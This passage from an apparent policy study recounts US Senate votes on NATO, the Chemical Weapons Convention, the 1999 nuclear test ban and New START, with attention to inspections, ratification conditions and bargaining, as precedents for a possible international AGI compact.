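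Taft objected mainly to the weapons. Under Article 3 members would build up their defences by "mutual aid", and the administration planned an arms programme that The Spectator's *American Foreign Policy* (1949) put at $1,400 million for the first year. Taft thought the treaty obliged Congress to pay for it. In a passage quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Robert Taft Foresaw the Dangers of NATO* (2025), he warned that Russia, ringed by newly armed neighbours, might conclude that the West was preparing to attack. The committee answered that approving the treaty would not commit anyone to the arms programme. This was legally correct, but Congress approved military aid that autumn, so Taft was right about where the treaty would lead.

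Kenneth Wherry of Nebraska, with Taft and Watkins, offered a reservation stating that Article 3 created no legal or moral duty to supply arms, "including atomic bombs and information relating thereto". Wherry pointed out that American law barred sharing atomic secrets but that a treaty could supersede it. The Senate rejected the reservation by 74 to 21. The treaty's supporters had repeatedly said that it imposed no duty to supply arms before an attack and that Congress could decide later, so the vote did not endorse sharing the bomb. An AGI compact might have to include the kind of promise that NATO's supporters disclaimed.

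Watkins proposed two reservations on the use of force. One stated that the United States "assumes no obligation" to assist other members by armed force unless Congress decided to in that case. It closely followed Lodge's wording on Article X and lost 84 to 11. The other, which denied even a moral commitment to fight, lost 87 to 8. Connally had just put into the record a letter from Acheson warning that reservations could force new talks with 11 countries, five of which had already ratified, and would make allies and enemies doubt American resolve.

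The Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 81st Congress, First Session* (1949) lists eleven Republicans and two Democrats as voting no. With 95 senators voting, the treaty needed 64 votes. Fifty Democrats voted for it, so it needed at least 14 Republicans, and 32 voted in favour. None of the opponents sat on the Foreign Relations Committee. Consultation may have won over the committee's members, although Acheson had also chosen to consult senators who were already sympathetic.

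One assurance from the hearings did not last. Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa asked whether the United States would have to station substantial numbers of troops in Europe more or less permanently, and Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'". After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Truman sent large forces to Europe. In April 1951 the Senate endorsed his decision by 69 to 21 but cautioned him against sending more troops without its approval.

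### Whether weaker commitments explain the votes

| | League Covenant | UN Charter | North Atlantic Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Preserve members' territory and independence | Carry out Security Council decisions | Treat an attack on one as an attack on all |
| Who decides on American force | Congress, on the Council's advice | Congress approves any forces for the Council, where the US has a veto | The United States, by its constitutional processes |
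| Exit | Two years' notice, with obligations met | No clause | One year's notice, after 20 years |
| Best Senate vote | 49–35, with reservations | 89–2 | 82–13 |

The new treaties avoided some of what senators had disliked in Wilson's Covenant. The Charter left out the part of the Covenant that had mattered most, the promise to preserve every member's borders, although one speaker in the 1945 debate put the overlap between the two documents at 80 per cent. The North Atlantic Treaty did promise defence, but to 11 specific countries rather than to every member of a worldwide league.

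But both treaties bound the United States more tightly than the League would have with Lodge's reservations. His disclaimer of any duty to defend other members won more than two thirds of the vote in 1920, while nearly the same words won only 11 votes in 1949. Senators may have thought the disclaimer unnecessary because Article 5 let each country choose its own response. But wording alone does not explain so large a change, since they still accepted a duty to assist that most of their predecessors had voted to strike out.

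Events explain much of the Senate's support. When the Washington Post questioned 88 senators in February 1949, a majority said they would vote for war if Russia invaded a member of the proposed pact, according to Papers Past. Truman drew on the same experience in his *Speech Asking the Senate to Ratify the North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), published by Teaching American History, arguing that the oceans no longer protected the country.

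American predominance also helped the treaties win Senate approval, partly because it let the United States shape the texts. In July 1949 the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, and its allies depended on its money and protection. The Europeans wanted a firmer guarantee than they got, but they were in no position to refuse Connally's safeguards.

The number of votes those safeguards won is uncertain. The treaty received 18 more votes than it needed, so it might have passed with a stricter Article 5 despite some defections. But Connally and Vandenberg, who led the treaty's supporters, had demanded changes. Walter George of Georgia, another senior Democrat, also expected difficulty if the pact implied an automatic declaration of war. The war and the Soviet threat probably explain most of the majority, and the wording kept the support of senators who wanted the alliance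 but would not give up the decision to fight.

### Later votes to admit allies

The Senate has repeatedly extended the promise in Article 5 to new countries. In January 1952 it approved the admission of Greece and Turkey by voice vote with only six senators present. It then reconsidered, asked Truman to return the document, and approved it again by 73 to 2. In 1955 it approved West Germany's admission by 76 to 2.

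Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 3 August the Senate consented by 95 to 1, with Rand Paul of Kentucky voting "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Vote on Amendment No. 5191* (2022). Paul had offered an amendment on declarations of war (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2022), which failed by 87 to 10. Josh Hawley of Missouri cast the only vote against admission, arguing that European commitments distracted the United States from China, its chief rival, as reported in WHYY's *Senate backs Finland, Sweden for NATO 95-1, rebuking Russia*. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, supported admission and pointed to the two countries' well-funded militaries.

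Senators also required the president to certify, before ratifying, that the new members would not increase the American share of NATO's common budgets. The vote is strong evidence that support for defending allies outlived the Cold War. It is weaker evidence that senators would accept a new kind of commitment, because they were adding two capable countries to an alliance whose terms the Senate had known for 73 years.

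## The Chemical Weapons Convention, approved in 1997 after nearly failing

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty, which placed their obligations on governments, it also affects private businesses, because it lets international inspectors enter American chemical plants, including those that have never made a weapon. This makes it the closest approved precedent for inspecting AI companies. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, seven months after Bill Clinton's administration had called off a vote that it would probably have lost.

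### Declarations and inspections

Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they hold, along with the plants that made them. They must also declare commercial plants that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and the chemicals closest to them. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* points out that most of these have little commercial use. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that can go into weapons but that industry also uses, some in very large quantities. Governments must report how much of these chemicals they expect their industries to produce.

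The Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, which carries out routine inspections of declared plants. Its inspectors check that a plant is doing what its owner declared and that nobody is diverting chemicals to weapons.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border, and it has no right under the Convention to refuse them. The host can protect secrets through "managed access", which lets it cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it tries to answer their concerns in some other way.

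The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote. The United States has no veto there, unlike in the UN Security Council. Approving the Convention therefore meant letting an outside body make decisions about American property, a kind of power the Senate had usually resisted giving away.

### From Reagan to the cancelled vote of 1996

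American diplomats began negotiating the Convention under Ronald Reagan and finished under George H. W. Bush, whose administration signed it in January 1993, a week before he left office. Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Democrats controlled the Senate throughout 1994 but did not take it up. Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader by 1997, stressed this in a speech recounting the treaty's history on the day of the final vote (Congressional Record, 1997).

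Republicans won the Senate in the 1994 elections, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who strongly opposed the treaty, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. To get the treaty past him, Democrats filibustered a State Department bill in late 1995 until Republicans agreed that the committee would send the treaty to the full Senate by the end of April 1996. The committee did so by 13 votes to 5, attaching 7 conditions and 11 declarations, according to its *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. In June, Democrats blocked a defence bill and won a promise of a floor vote by mid-September.

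A week before the deadline for that vote, Lott asked Clinton to declassify what intelligence agencies had concluded about the treaty. The administration released some of their judgements, which helped the opponents. In 1993 the agencies had called their ability to monitor compliance "severely limited" and warned that a determined country could use delays and managed access to hide a small weapons programme. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, replied that the agencies had to look for chemical weapons with or without a treaty, and that inspections would give them another source of information.

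On 12 September Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, asked Lott to cancel the vote. Lott believed the treaty would have failed, and said he would have voted against it. The treaty returned to the committee when that Congress ended, so its supporters lost the committee approval they had fought for.

The presidential election probably hurt the treaty. Conrad Burns of Montana, who opposed it, later said it had become caught up in the campaign. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate, raised objections to it that September but endorsed it the following April. By then negotiators had added many safeguards, so the end of the campaign does not fully explain why Republicans changed their minds.

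### What Helms received

Helms could block the treaty again in 1997. In March Lott wrote to Clinton that Helms was unlikely to consider the next steps until the administration presented a plan to reorganise the foreign affairs agencies. Lott later denied that this was a trade and called it "a simple statement of reality".

The administration nevertheless made the concessions. About a year before the vote, Clinton had vetoed a bill that would have dismantled one foreign affairs agency. In the week before the vote, he agreed to abolish two, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency, and to move many functions of the foreign aid agency into the State Department. He also agreed to send the Senate two changes to other arms control treaties but refused to send a third. Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, opened talks with Congress about reforming the United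 Nations.

The Senate worked from Helms's draft of the resolution of ratification, which contained 33 conditions. Negotiators for the two sides had agreed on 28 of them, according to the Congressional Record. Supporters had to win a majority vote to remove each of the other five, and the rules did not let them offer milder versions. As part of the same arrangement, the Senate voted on a bill by Jon Kyl of Arizona, another leading opponent, that set penalties for acquiring or using chemical and biological weapons. It passed 53 to 44, according to Voteview.

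In exchange, Helms let the treaty go to the floor without another committee vote, though he still opposed it. Much of what the administration conceded had nothing to do with chemical weapons, which shows that a chairman can demand major concessions for allowing a vote on a treaty he plans to vote against.

### The five disputed conditions

The Congressional Record prints the conditions as Helms submitted them.

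| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 29 | Russia must first ratify the Convention, comply with it and make progress on earlier chemical weapons agreements |
| 30 | Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea, China and all state sponsors of terrorism must first join |
| 31 | The president must refuse all inspectors from state sponsors of terrorism and from countries that had recently violated US non-proliferation law |
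| 32 | Members must first delete Article X of the Convention and amend Article XI |
| 33 | Intelligence agencies must first be highly confident of detecting a violation involving one metric ton of chemical agent within a year |

Supporters called all but condition 31 "killers", because each required the president, before ratifying, to certify something that he could not truthfully certify or that depended on foreign governments. Condition 32 demanded amendments that any one member could block, and more than 160 countries had signed the Convention. Condition 33 set a standard that the intelligence agencies had already said they could not meet.

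The Senate voted first on condition 30. Opponents argued that the treaty would bind only countries that posed no danger. Richard Lugar of Indiana, the leading Republican supporter, replied that the United States should not let Iraq or North Korea decide which treaties it joined. Joseph Biden of Delaware, who managed the debate for the Democrats, pointed out that the same opponents thought the treaty would be worthless even if those countries joined. The Senate removed the condition by 71 to 29, with all 45 Democrats and 26 Republicans in favor.

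On condition 29, opponents pointed out that Russia had the world's largest stockpile and had not carried out a 1990 agreement with the United States to destroy chemical weapons. Supporters answered that American ratification would put pressure on Moscow. Russia ratified later in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). This fits the supporters' prediction but does not prove that American ratification caused Russia's, since Russian legislators had already told Lugar that they thought the treaty was in Russia's interest and were mainly worried about the cost.

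Lott hoped to save Condition 31, which would not have kept the United States out of the Convention. The Convention already allowed a country to refuse particular inspectors. Supporters of the treaty objected to requiring the United States to refuse all inspectors of certain nationalities, and wanted to put a more flexible rule in the implementing law.

The most serious dispute was over condition 32. Article X of the Convention provided for members to help one another defend against chemical attack, and Article XI discouraged restrictions on peaceful trade in chemicals. Dick Cheney, a former defence secretary, warned that sharing such technology with countries like Iran could make the accord worse than no treaty. Helms compared the articles to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's provisions on peaceful nuclear technology, which Russia was using to justify selling Iran a reactor.

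Clinton answered these fears in a letter to Lott on the morning of the vote, writing that he would "be prepared to withdraw from the treaty", in consultation with Congress, if member countries used the two articles to spread chemical weapons, compromise American protective equipment or undermine export controls. Lott told the Senate this was an assurance that the United States would withdraw. The letter's wording is weaker than that, and Burns complained that it could support either side of the argument. Supporters removed all five conditions by the end of the day.

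### The deadline and the final vote

The Convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, whether or not the United States had joined. Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, listed the consequences of missing the date. The country would have no seat on the Executive Council for at least a year, just as the council was writing detailed rules for inspections. The OPCW would not hire Americans as inspectors, and American chemical exporters would face new restrictions.

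In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1997) called the deadline artificial and blamed the administration for it. But the date followed from the treaty's terms, and by then 74 other countries had ratified. The Senate could have voted later in the year, but waiting would have had drawbacks that senators could identify.

Lott announced his support after the vote on condition 30, which he had wanted to keep. He doubted that the treaty would end the threat from chemical weapons or that anyone could verify it well enough, but concluded that the United States would be "marginally better off" inside it. He cited the views of senior military commanders and the credibility of two presidents who had committed the country to the treaty. He also said that Clinton's letter and the 28 agreed conditions had eased his concerns.

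Lott's effect on the result is hard to measure. The 71 votes to remove condition 30, cast before his speech, suggest that support was already near or above two thirds. He may have had more effect earlier, when he negotiated the terms of the debate and brought the treaty to the floor.

The Senate approved the Convention with 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans in favour and 26 Republicans against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 51*). It would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. *The United States and Multilateral Treaties* (Thimm, 2016) attributes American reluctance to join treaties mainly to domestic institutions, and its chapter on the Convention is titled "Barely Ratified". Clinton ratified the Convention the day after the vote, four days before it took effect.

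### Why chemical companies supported inspections

Although their companies faced inspection, the chief executives of 53 large chemical manufacturers, including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, signed a letter in favour of the convention. They had two main reasons.

The companies would have lost business if the United States had stayed out, because the Convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined. American exporters would have needed certificates from the final users of certain chemicals as soon as the treaty took effect, and would have faced a ban on trade in some chemicals after three years. The executives warned of losing hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales, and Wellstone put the possible loss at up to $600 million. Rejecting the treaty would therefore not have let the companies keep trading under the existing rules.

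The manufacturers had also helped write the Convention's protections for confidential business information, and said they had tested the treaty thoroughly. Before the Senate added further safeguards for trade secrets, they had already concluded that the treaty's benefits far outweighed its costs.

James Inhofe of Oklahoma objected that the industry's trade association represented only 192 companies, mostly large ones. He said thousands of smaller businesses would also fall under the rules, and that most opposed the treaty because it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Large exporters had more to lose from trade restrictions and could more easily afford the paperwork. Still, their support made it hard for opponents to claim that inspections would ruin the chemical industry, and it gave Republicans who usually sided with business a reason to vote yes.

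### Why the armed forces supported the ban

The United States had already decided to give up chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress ordered the existing stockpile destroyed, and by 1997 the legal deadline was the end of 2004. Lugar said the country had found the weapons unreliable, unstable and dangerous. The treaty therefore required other countries to do what the United States was already doing, and American commanders did not have to give up any weapon they planned to keep.

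General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that the Convention would slow the spread of chemical weapons and make American troops less likely to face them in a regional war. Sixteen senior officers, including Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf, signed a letter of support. But four former defence secretaries opposed the treaty, and Schwarzkopf admitted under questioning from Inhofe that he did not know all its details. The opponents mainly complained about cheating, technology sharing and inspections. Their case would have been stronger if the ban had taken away something the armed forces wanted.

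### The conditions that stayed

The 28 conditions bind the president (U.S. Senate, 1997). Article XXII of the Convention forbids reservations to its main text, so senators could not openly change the United States' obligations to other members. They claimed a constitutional right to make reservations anyway but did not use it. Instead, they told the president how to carry out the treaty and required him to certify several facts before ratifying it.

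Two conditions directly limited inspections. Condition 18 required the president to certify that no samples collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Condition 28 required search warrants when a site's owner refused entry. Officials would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection, but only an administrative warrant, which has a lower standard of proof, for a routine one.

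Senators also used money to influence the OPCW. They capped the regular annual American contribution at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, and required the government to withhold half its dues unless the organisation set up an independent oversight office. The same penalty could apply if an OPCW employee leaked an American company's secrets and the organisation did not waive that person's legal immunity. The Arms Control Association warned that the United States could eventually lose its vote if it withheld dues. The Senate had tried to prevent this by declaring that if Congress refused to pay, that was beyond the executive's control, but the association doubted that this would work.

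Several conditions addressed the fears about Articles X and XI. Condition 15 barred the United States from contributing to the Convention's fund for defensive assistance, and limited US aid to countries such as Iran to medical antidotes and treatment. Condition 7 protected the export controls of the Australia Group, 30 countries that coordinate their restrictions on chemical and biological materials. Every member of the group had to confirm, at a high diplomatic level, that it considered those controls compatible with the Convention and would maintain them. Clinton had all the confirmations by the day of the vote.

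Condition 26 allowed the American military to keep using tear gas in some peacekeeping and other operations. The Convention forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare", and the Arms Control Association thought some members might question whether the condition complied with this rule.

Other conditions gave senators a continuing role. The administration had to offer briefings on compliance at least four times a year. If another country was still seriously violating the treaty more than a year after the president identified the violation, he had to consult the Senate about a resolution supporting continued American membership.

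### The 1998 implementing law

Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* that October, about 18 months after the United States joined the convention. The law makes it illegal to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection, but it also writes the warrant requirement and the ban on sending samples abroad into domestic law.

The warrant rules leave inspections workable. Under the U.S. Code, the government must tell the judge what it knows about why the OPCW selected a site. For an administrative warrant, the judge must act promptly once officials submit an affidavit showing that the legal requirements are met. The Code also lets the president reject an individual inspector who would threaten national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision. This is the flexible power that supporters had preferred to condition 31.

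Another provision goes beyond anything in the 28 conditions by letting the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The U.S. Code requires him to use this power consistently with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons, but the decision is his. Since the Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, a refusal could be legal under American law and still breach the treaty.

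### Did the conditions weaken the treaty?

Helms thought the conditions were too weak. After losing the five votes, he dismissed Clinton's letter as "empty promises" and said the treaty would do harm by helping hostile countries obtain chemical technology. Lott thought the conditions had improved the resolution. Clinton (1997) promised in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* to carry them out while preserving his constitutional authority.

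Most of the 28 conditions did little damage to the Convention. Those that required reports to Congress or limited American aid did not change the ban, the duty to destroy stockpiles or the system of declarations. The warrant requirement also has a basis in the Convention, because the rules on challenge inspections let a country take account of its constitutional limits on searches.

The restrictions on samples and the security exception are harder to defend. Inspectors who cannot send a sample to a laboratory abroad must rely on analysis in the country they are investigating. A president could use the security exception to protect a military secret unrelated to chemical weapons. That concern is reasonable, but managed access already offered a way to protect such secrets without turning inspectors away. Other governments can also cite the American example to justify similar limits, much as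 other countries could use Connally's World Court reservation against the United States. The restrictions therefore weakened a system that American officials had promoted as a way to catch cheating elsewhere.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the security exception has had little chance to interfere with one. Congress added the exception by ordinary legislation, after the Senate had consented and other governments had accepted the United States as a member.

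## Two nuclear treaties: the test ban rejected in 1999 and New START approved in 2010

On 13 October 1999, two and a half years after approving the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. On 22 December 2010 it voted 71 to 26 to approve New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Democratic presidents had submitted both treaties, and most Republicans voted against both. Of the 51 senators who opposed the test ban, 22 were still in office for the vote on New START. Twelve opposed it, seven voted for it and three were absent.

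### What the test ban would have required

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small, and has no expiry date. Ratification would have made existing US policy permanent. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992, when George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending tests, and Bill Clinton had continued the pause. Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, in September 1996, and sent it to the Senate a year later.

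The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. Some record vibrations in the ground, some detect sound waves in the oceans or the atmosphere, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. A member that suspects a test can also request an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 countries on an executive council vote for it. The United States would have had no veto, but inspections would have been harder to start than challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which proceed unless three quarters of that convention's executive council objects.

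The ban takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. According to the Congressional Record, 26 of them had done so by October 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, so American consent would not have brought the treaty into force. Senators who wanted to wait faced no deadline like the one that had helped the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The vote that Democrats demanded

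Jesse Helms, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take up the test ban for two years. He said his committee would first have to vote on changes to a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, neither of which Clinton had sent to the Senate. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that in July 1999 all 45 Democrats signed a letter urging Helms to hold hearings and send the treaty to the floor. When he ignored them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business.

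Trent Lott, the majority leader, then surprised the Democrats by offering a vote, confident that he could defeat the treaty. AIP's *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a bulletin for physicists, observed that a majority party can schedule a vote when it thinks it has the votes to win. Lott first proposed holding the vote on 7 October. Democrats refused, and Helms said he was "absolutely astonished", according to the Congressional Record. On 1 October, after consulting the White House, they accepted a vote on 12 October, believing the alternative was no vote until the next Congress.

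The Senate's 1999 agreement on the test ban treaty brought it to the floor without a committee vote and let each party's leader offer only one amendment to the resolution of ratification. This left the administration little room to write conditions that might win over doubtful senators. Before the 1997 vote on the chemical weapons treaty, the two sides had negotiated 28 conditions. The administration also began its public campaign for the test ban only after the vote was scheduled.

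Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, put a list into the Congressional Record to show how unusual this was. The Foreign Relations Committee had held one day of hearings on the test ban, compared with 23 on a 1987 missile treaty, 19 on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) and 14 on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Helms replied that three committees had held a total of seven hearings and that the Senate had scheduled 22 hours of floor debate, four more than for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lott expected the debate to take only 15 or 16 hours, which was still not unusually short. Losing the committee stage hurt the treaty's supporters more, because they might have negotiated there.

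### The failed attempt to postpone

By 5 October Daschle and Lott knew the treaty lacked the votes and had begun to discuss a delay. Lott wanted Clinton to ask for one and to promise not to bring the treaty up again during his presidency. Clinton made the request in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. The next day Daschle offered not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed.

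But changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators. Helms, Jon Kyl, James Inhofe and Robert Smith of New Hampshire wanted the Senate to reject the treaty, and they blocked the deal. They also had a legal reason for wanting a formal vote. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. Helms argued that a rejection would free the next president from this duty. Daschle answered that only a president could end the duty.

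Sixty-two senators signed a letter saying they would prefer to delay. There were only 45 Democrats, so at least 17 of the signers were not Democrats. The signers could have acted on that preference by voting against returning to the treaty, which the Senate had set aside to deal with a spending bill and could take up again only by majority vote. When Lott moved to return to it on 13 October, the motion passed 55 to 45, with every Democrat against and everyone else in favour. John Warner and Richard Lugar, who had both signed the letter, voted with Lott, as did the four Republicans who voted for the treaty itself a few hours later.

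That evening 44 Democrats and those four Republicans voted for the treaty, and 50 Republicans and Smith, who had left the party, voted against it. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat who had complained about the short debate, as answering "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. It did not win even a simple majority, so it would also have failed as a congressional-executive agreement.

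The procedural vote is good evidence of party loyalty but weaker evidence about the treaty itself, since senators can support their leader on the schedule and still sincerely object to the treaty. Lugar, who had led the Republican supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, regretted the timing of the test ban vote but said the treaty was unverifiable and would stop the United States from modernising its arsenal. Hostility to Clinton cannot fully explain Republican opposition to the test ban, because twenty-nine Republicans had voted for the convention in 1997 under the same president and majority leader. Relations had worsened since then, however, and the Senate had tried Clinton on impeachment charges early in 1999.

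On 8 October 1999 the leaders of three US allies, France, Britain and Germany, published a joint appeal in the New York Times asking the Senate to approve the test ban treaty. The appeal had no visible effect on the vote.

### Whether old warheads would still work

Kyl made the most detailed case that the United States might need to test again. A warhead's own radiation changes its parts over time in ways that physicists could not fully predict. Gold, for example, corrodes inside a warhead but not in nature. When engineers had found faults in the past, they had tested their repairs by exploding a repaired weapon. The arsenal had also shrunk from 32 types of warhead in the mid-1980s to eight, with a ninth in reserve, so a fault in one design would affect more of it. The average warhead was 15 years old, and the country had never relied on an arsenal that old. Kyl added that a future president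 might want new designs, for instance to destroy bunkers under hundreds of feet of rock.

The administration's answer was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which cost $4.5 billion a year. Its scientists used computer simulations, laboratory experiments and data from more than 1,000 past tests to judge whether warheads would still work. Kyl replied that the programme would not be fully running until 2010 or later and that the price of one of its main facilities had just risen by a third.

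On 7 October the directors of the three weapons laboratories, John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore and Paul Robinson of Sandia, testified that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the programme would succeed. When Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted six safeguards Clinton had set out in 1995. In a joint statement the next day, they said there could never be a permanent guarantee, but that they were "confident" of maintaining the arsenal without tests.

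Both sides then quoted the directors. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, cited their joint statement, and Inhofe read out a passage in which Robinson had said that giving up tests meant living "with uncertainty". Neither senator misrepresented the directors, whose support was real but conditional. Conditional support from experts was poorly suited to winning this vote, because Democrats needed to reassure 22 senators from outside their party, while the treaty's opponents needed only 34 senators to remain in doubt.

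The last of Clinton's six safeguards covered failure of the programme. If the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify an important type of warhead, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume testing. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, called the right to withdraw "more theoretical than practical", because a president would hesitate to abandon a treaty with so many members. Kissinger had first asked for a postponement, then came out against the treaty on the day of the vote.

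Later evidence supports the laboratory directors' prediction. The United States has kept its nuclear arsenal for another 27 years without an explosive test, and successive administrations have continued to judge it reliable. Senators in 1999 could not know this would happen, and the treaty would have bound the country permanently on the basis of that prediction.

### Whether anyone would notice a small test

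The monitoring network was designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 1,000 tons of conventional explosive. Kyl argued that a country could hide a blast of that size by "decoupling" it, which means setting it off in a large underground chamber that muffles the shock. This can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70, so a 1,000-ton explosion can look like one of about 14 tons.

William Cohen, the secretary of defence, and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that some small tests would escape notice but said these would not matter militarily. Cohen pointed out that the treaty's hundreds of new stations would add to what the United States could detect on its own.

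The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much a country could learn from a test small enough to hide. Kyl said that the United States needed tests of 1,000 to 10,000 tons to prove a new design, but that other countries might manage with smaller ones. Supporters of the treaty thought a ban would preserve the American lead, since no country had tested more than the United States. Kissinger doubted this, writing that the United States had won the Cold War partly by increasing its technological edge rather than freezing it. Opponents of an allied AGI compact could use the same argument against any promise to slow the American project.

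Robinson said that the United States would probably obey a total ban scrupulously, and that it would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if other countries tested just below the level of detection.

The dispute has continued. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), a US under secretary of state, accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded", as Singh reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

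If the accusation is correct, it supports Kyl's claim that countries would try to cheat this way. It also gives Cohen some support, because American officials say a station in the treaty's own network picked up the signal (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). On 30 September 2026 the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to recognise decoupled blasts (NNSA, 2026).

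### The 1963 test ban

The Senate had approved a narrower ban 36 years earlier. In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had failed to agree on how many inspections a total ban would require, so they left underground testing out of the ban. The treaty needed no inspectors because countries could detect most of the forbidden tests from a distance.

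The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts about this treaty but backed it in return for four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better means of detecting foreign tests. President John F. Kennedy promised all four. On 24 September 1963 the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, and 55 Democrats and 25 Republicans voted in favour.

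This was a side payment, a benefit outside a treaty that its supporters offer in return for votes or endorsements. It gave the defence establishment much of what it wanted. Most US nuclear tests took place after 1963 and were carried out underground.

Clinton's safeguards of 1995 repeated three of Kennedy's almost exactly. He could not repeat the most valuable one, continued underground testing, because his treaty would have banned it, so he offered the stewardship programme instead. Shelton and most of the living former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs accepted the bargain, but six former secretaries of defence had concerns about the treaty. James Schlesinger, one of the six, testified that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline without tests, and he particularly disliked the ban's permanence.

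Senators also accepted limits on underground nuclear explosions when the limits still allowed testing. In September 1990 they voted 98 to 0 to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union on underground explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562*. It capped single blasts at the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT, and a companion treaty set the same limit for weapons tests. Leaders had signed both treaties in the 1970s, but the Senate approved them only after negotiators strengthened the rules for checking compliance.

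### What New START limited

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more. The two countries had seven years to meet the limits.

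Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The two governments also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or destroyed missiles. A joint commission dealt with practical problems, but it could not overrule either country. The treaty would last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five.

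The United States gave up little under these limits. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the country had about 1,800 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules, so it had to remove 250 from deployment, or 14 per cent, and could keep them in storage. The armed forces could still replace every missile, submarine and bomber they had.

Critics of New START complained that Russia, with 1,537 deployed warheads, was already below the treaty's ceiling and would give up nothing. But American inspectors had had no access to Russian bases since START I expired in December 2009, and rejecting New START would have kept them out. A senator who doubted that Russia could be trusted had a reason to want them back. Rejecting the test ban involved no similar loss, because the American pause on testing continued either way.

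### Eight months of hearings and bargaining

In December 2009, before New START was signed, all 40 Republican senators and Joseph Lieberman, an independent, wrote to Obama that they would link any new treaty to a plan for modernising the nuclear arsenal. Their 41 votes were more than enough to block a treaty, and Obama, unlike Wilson in 1919, negotiated over their demand.

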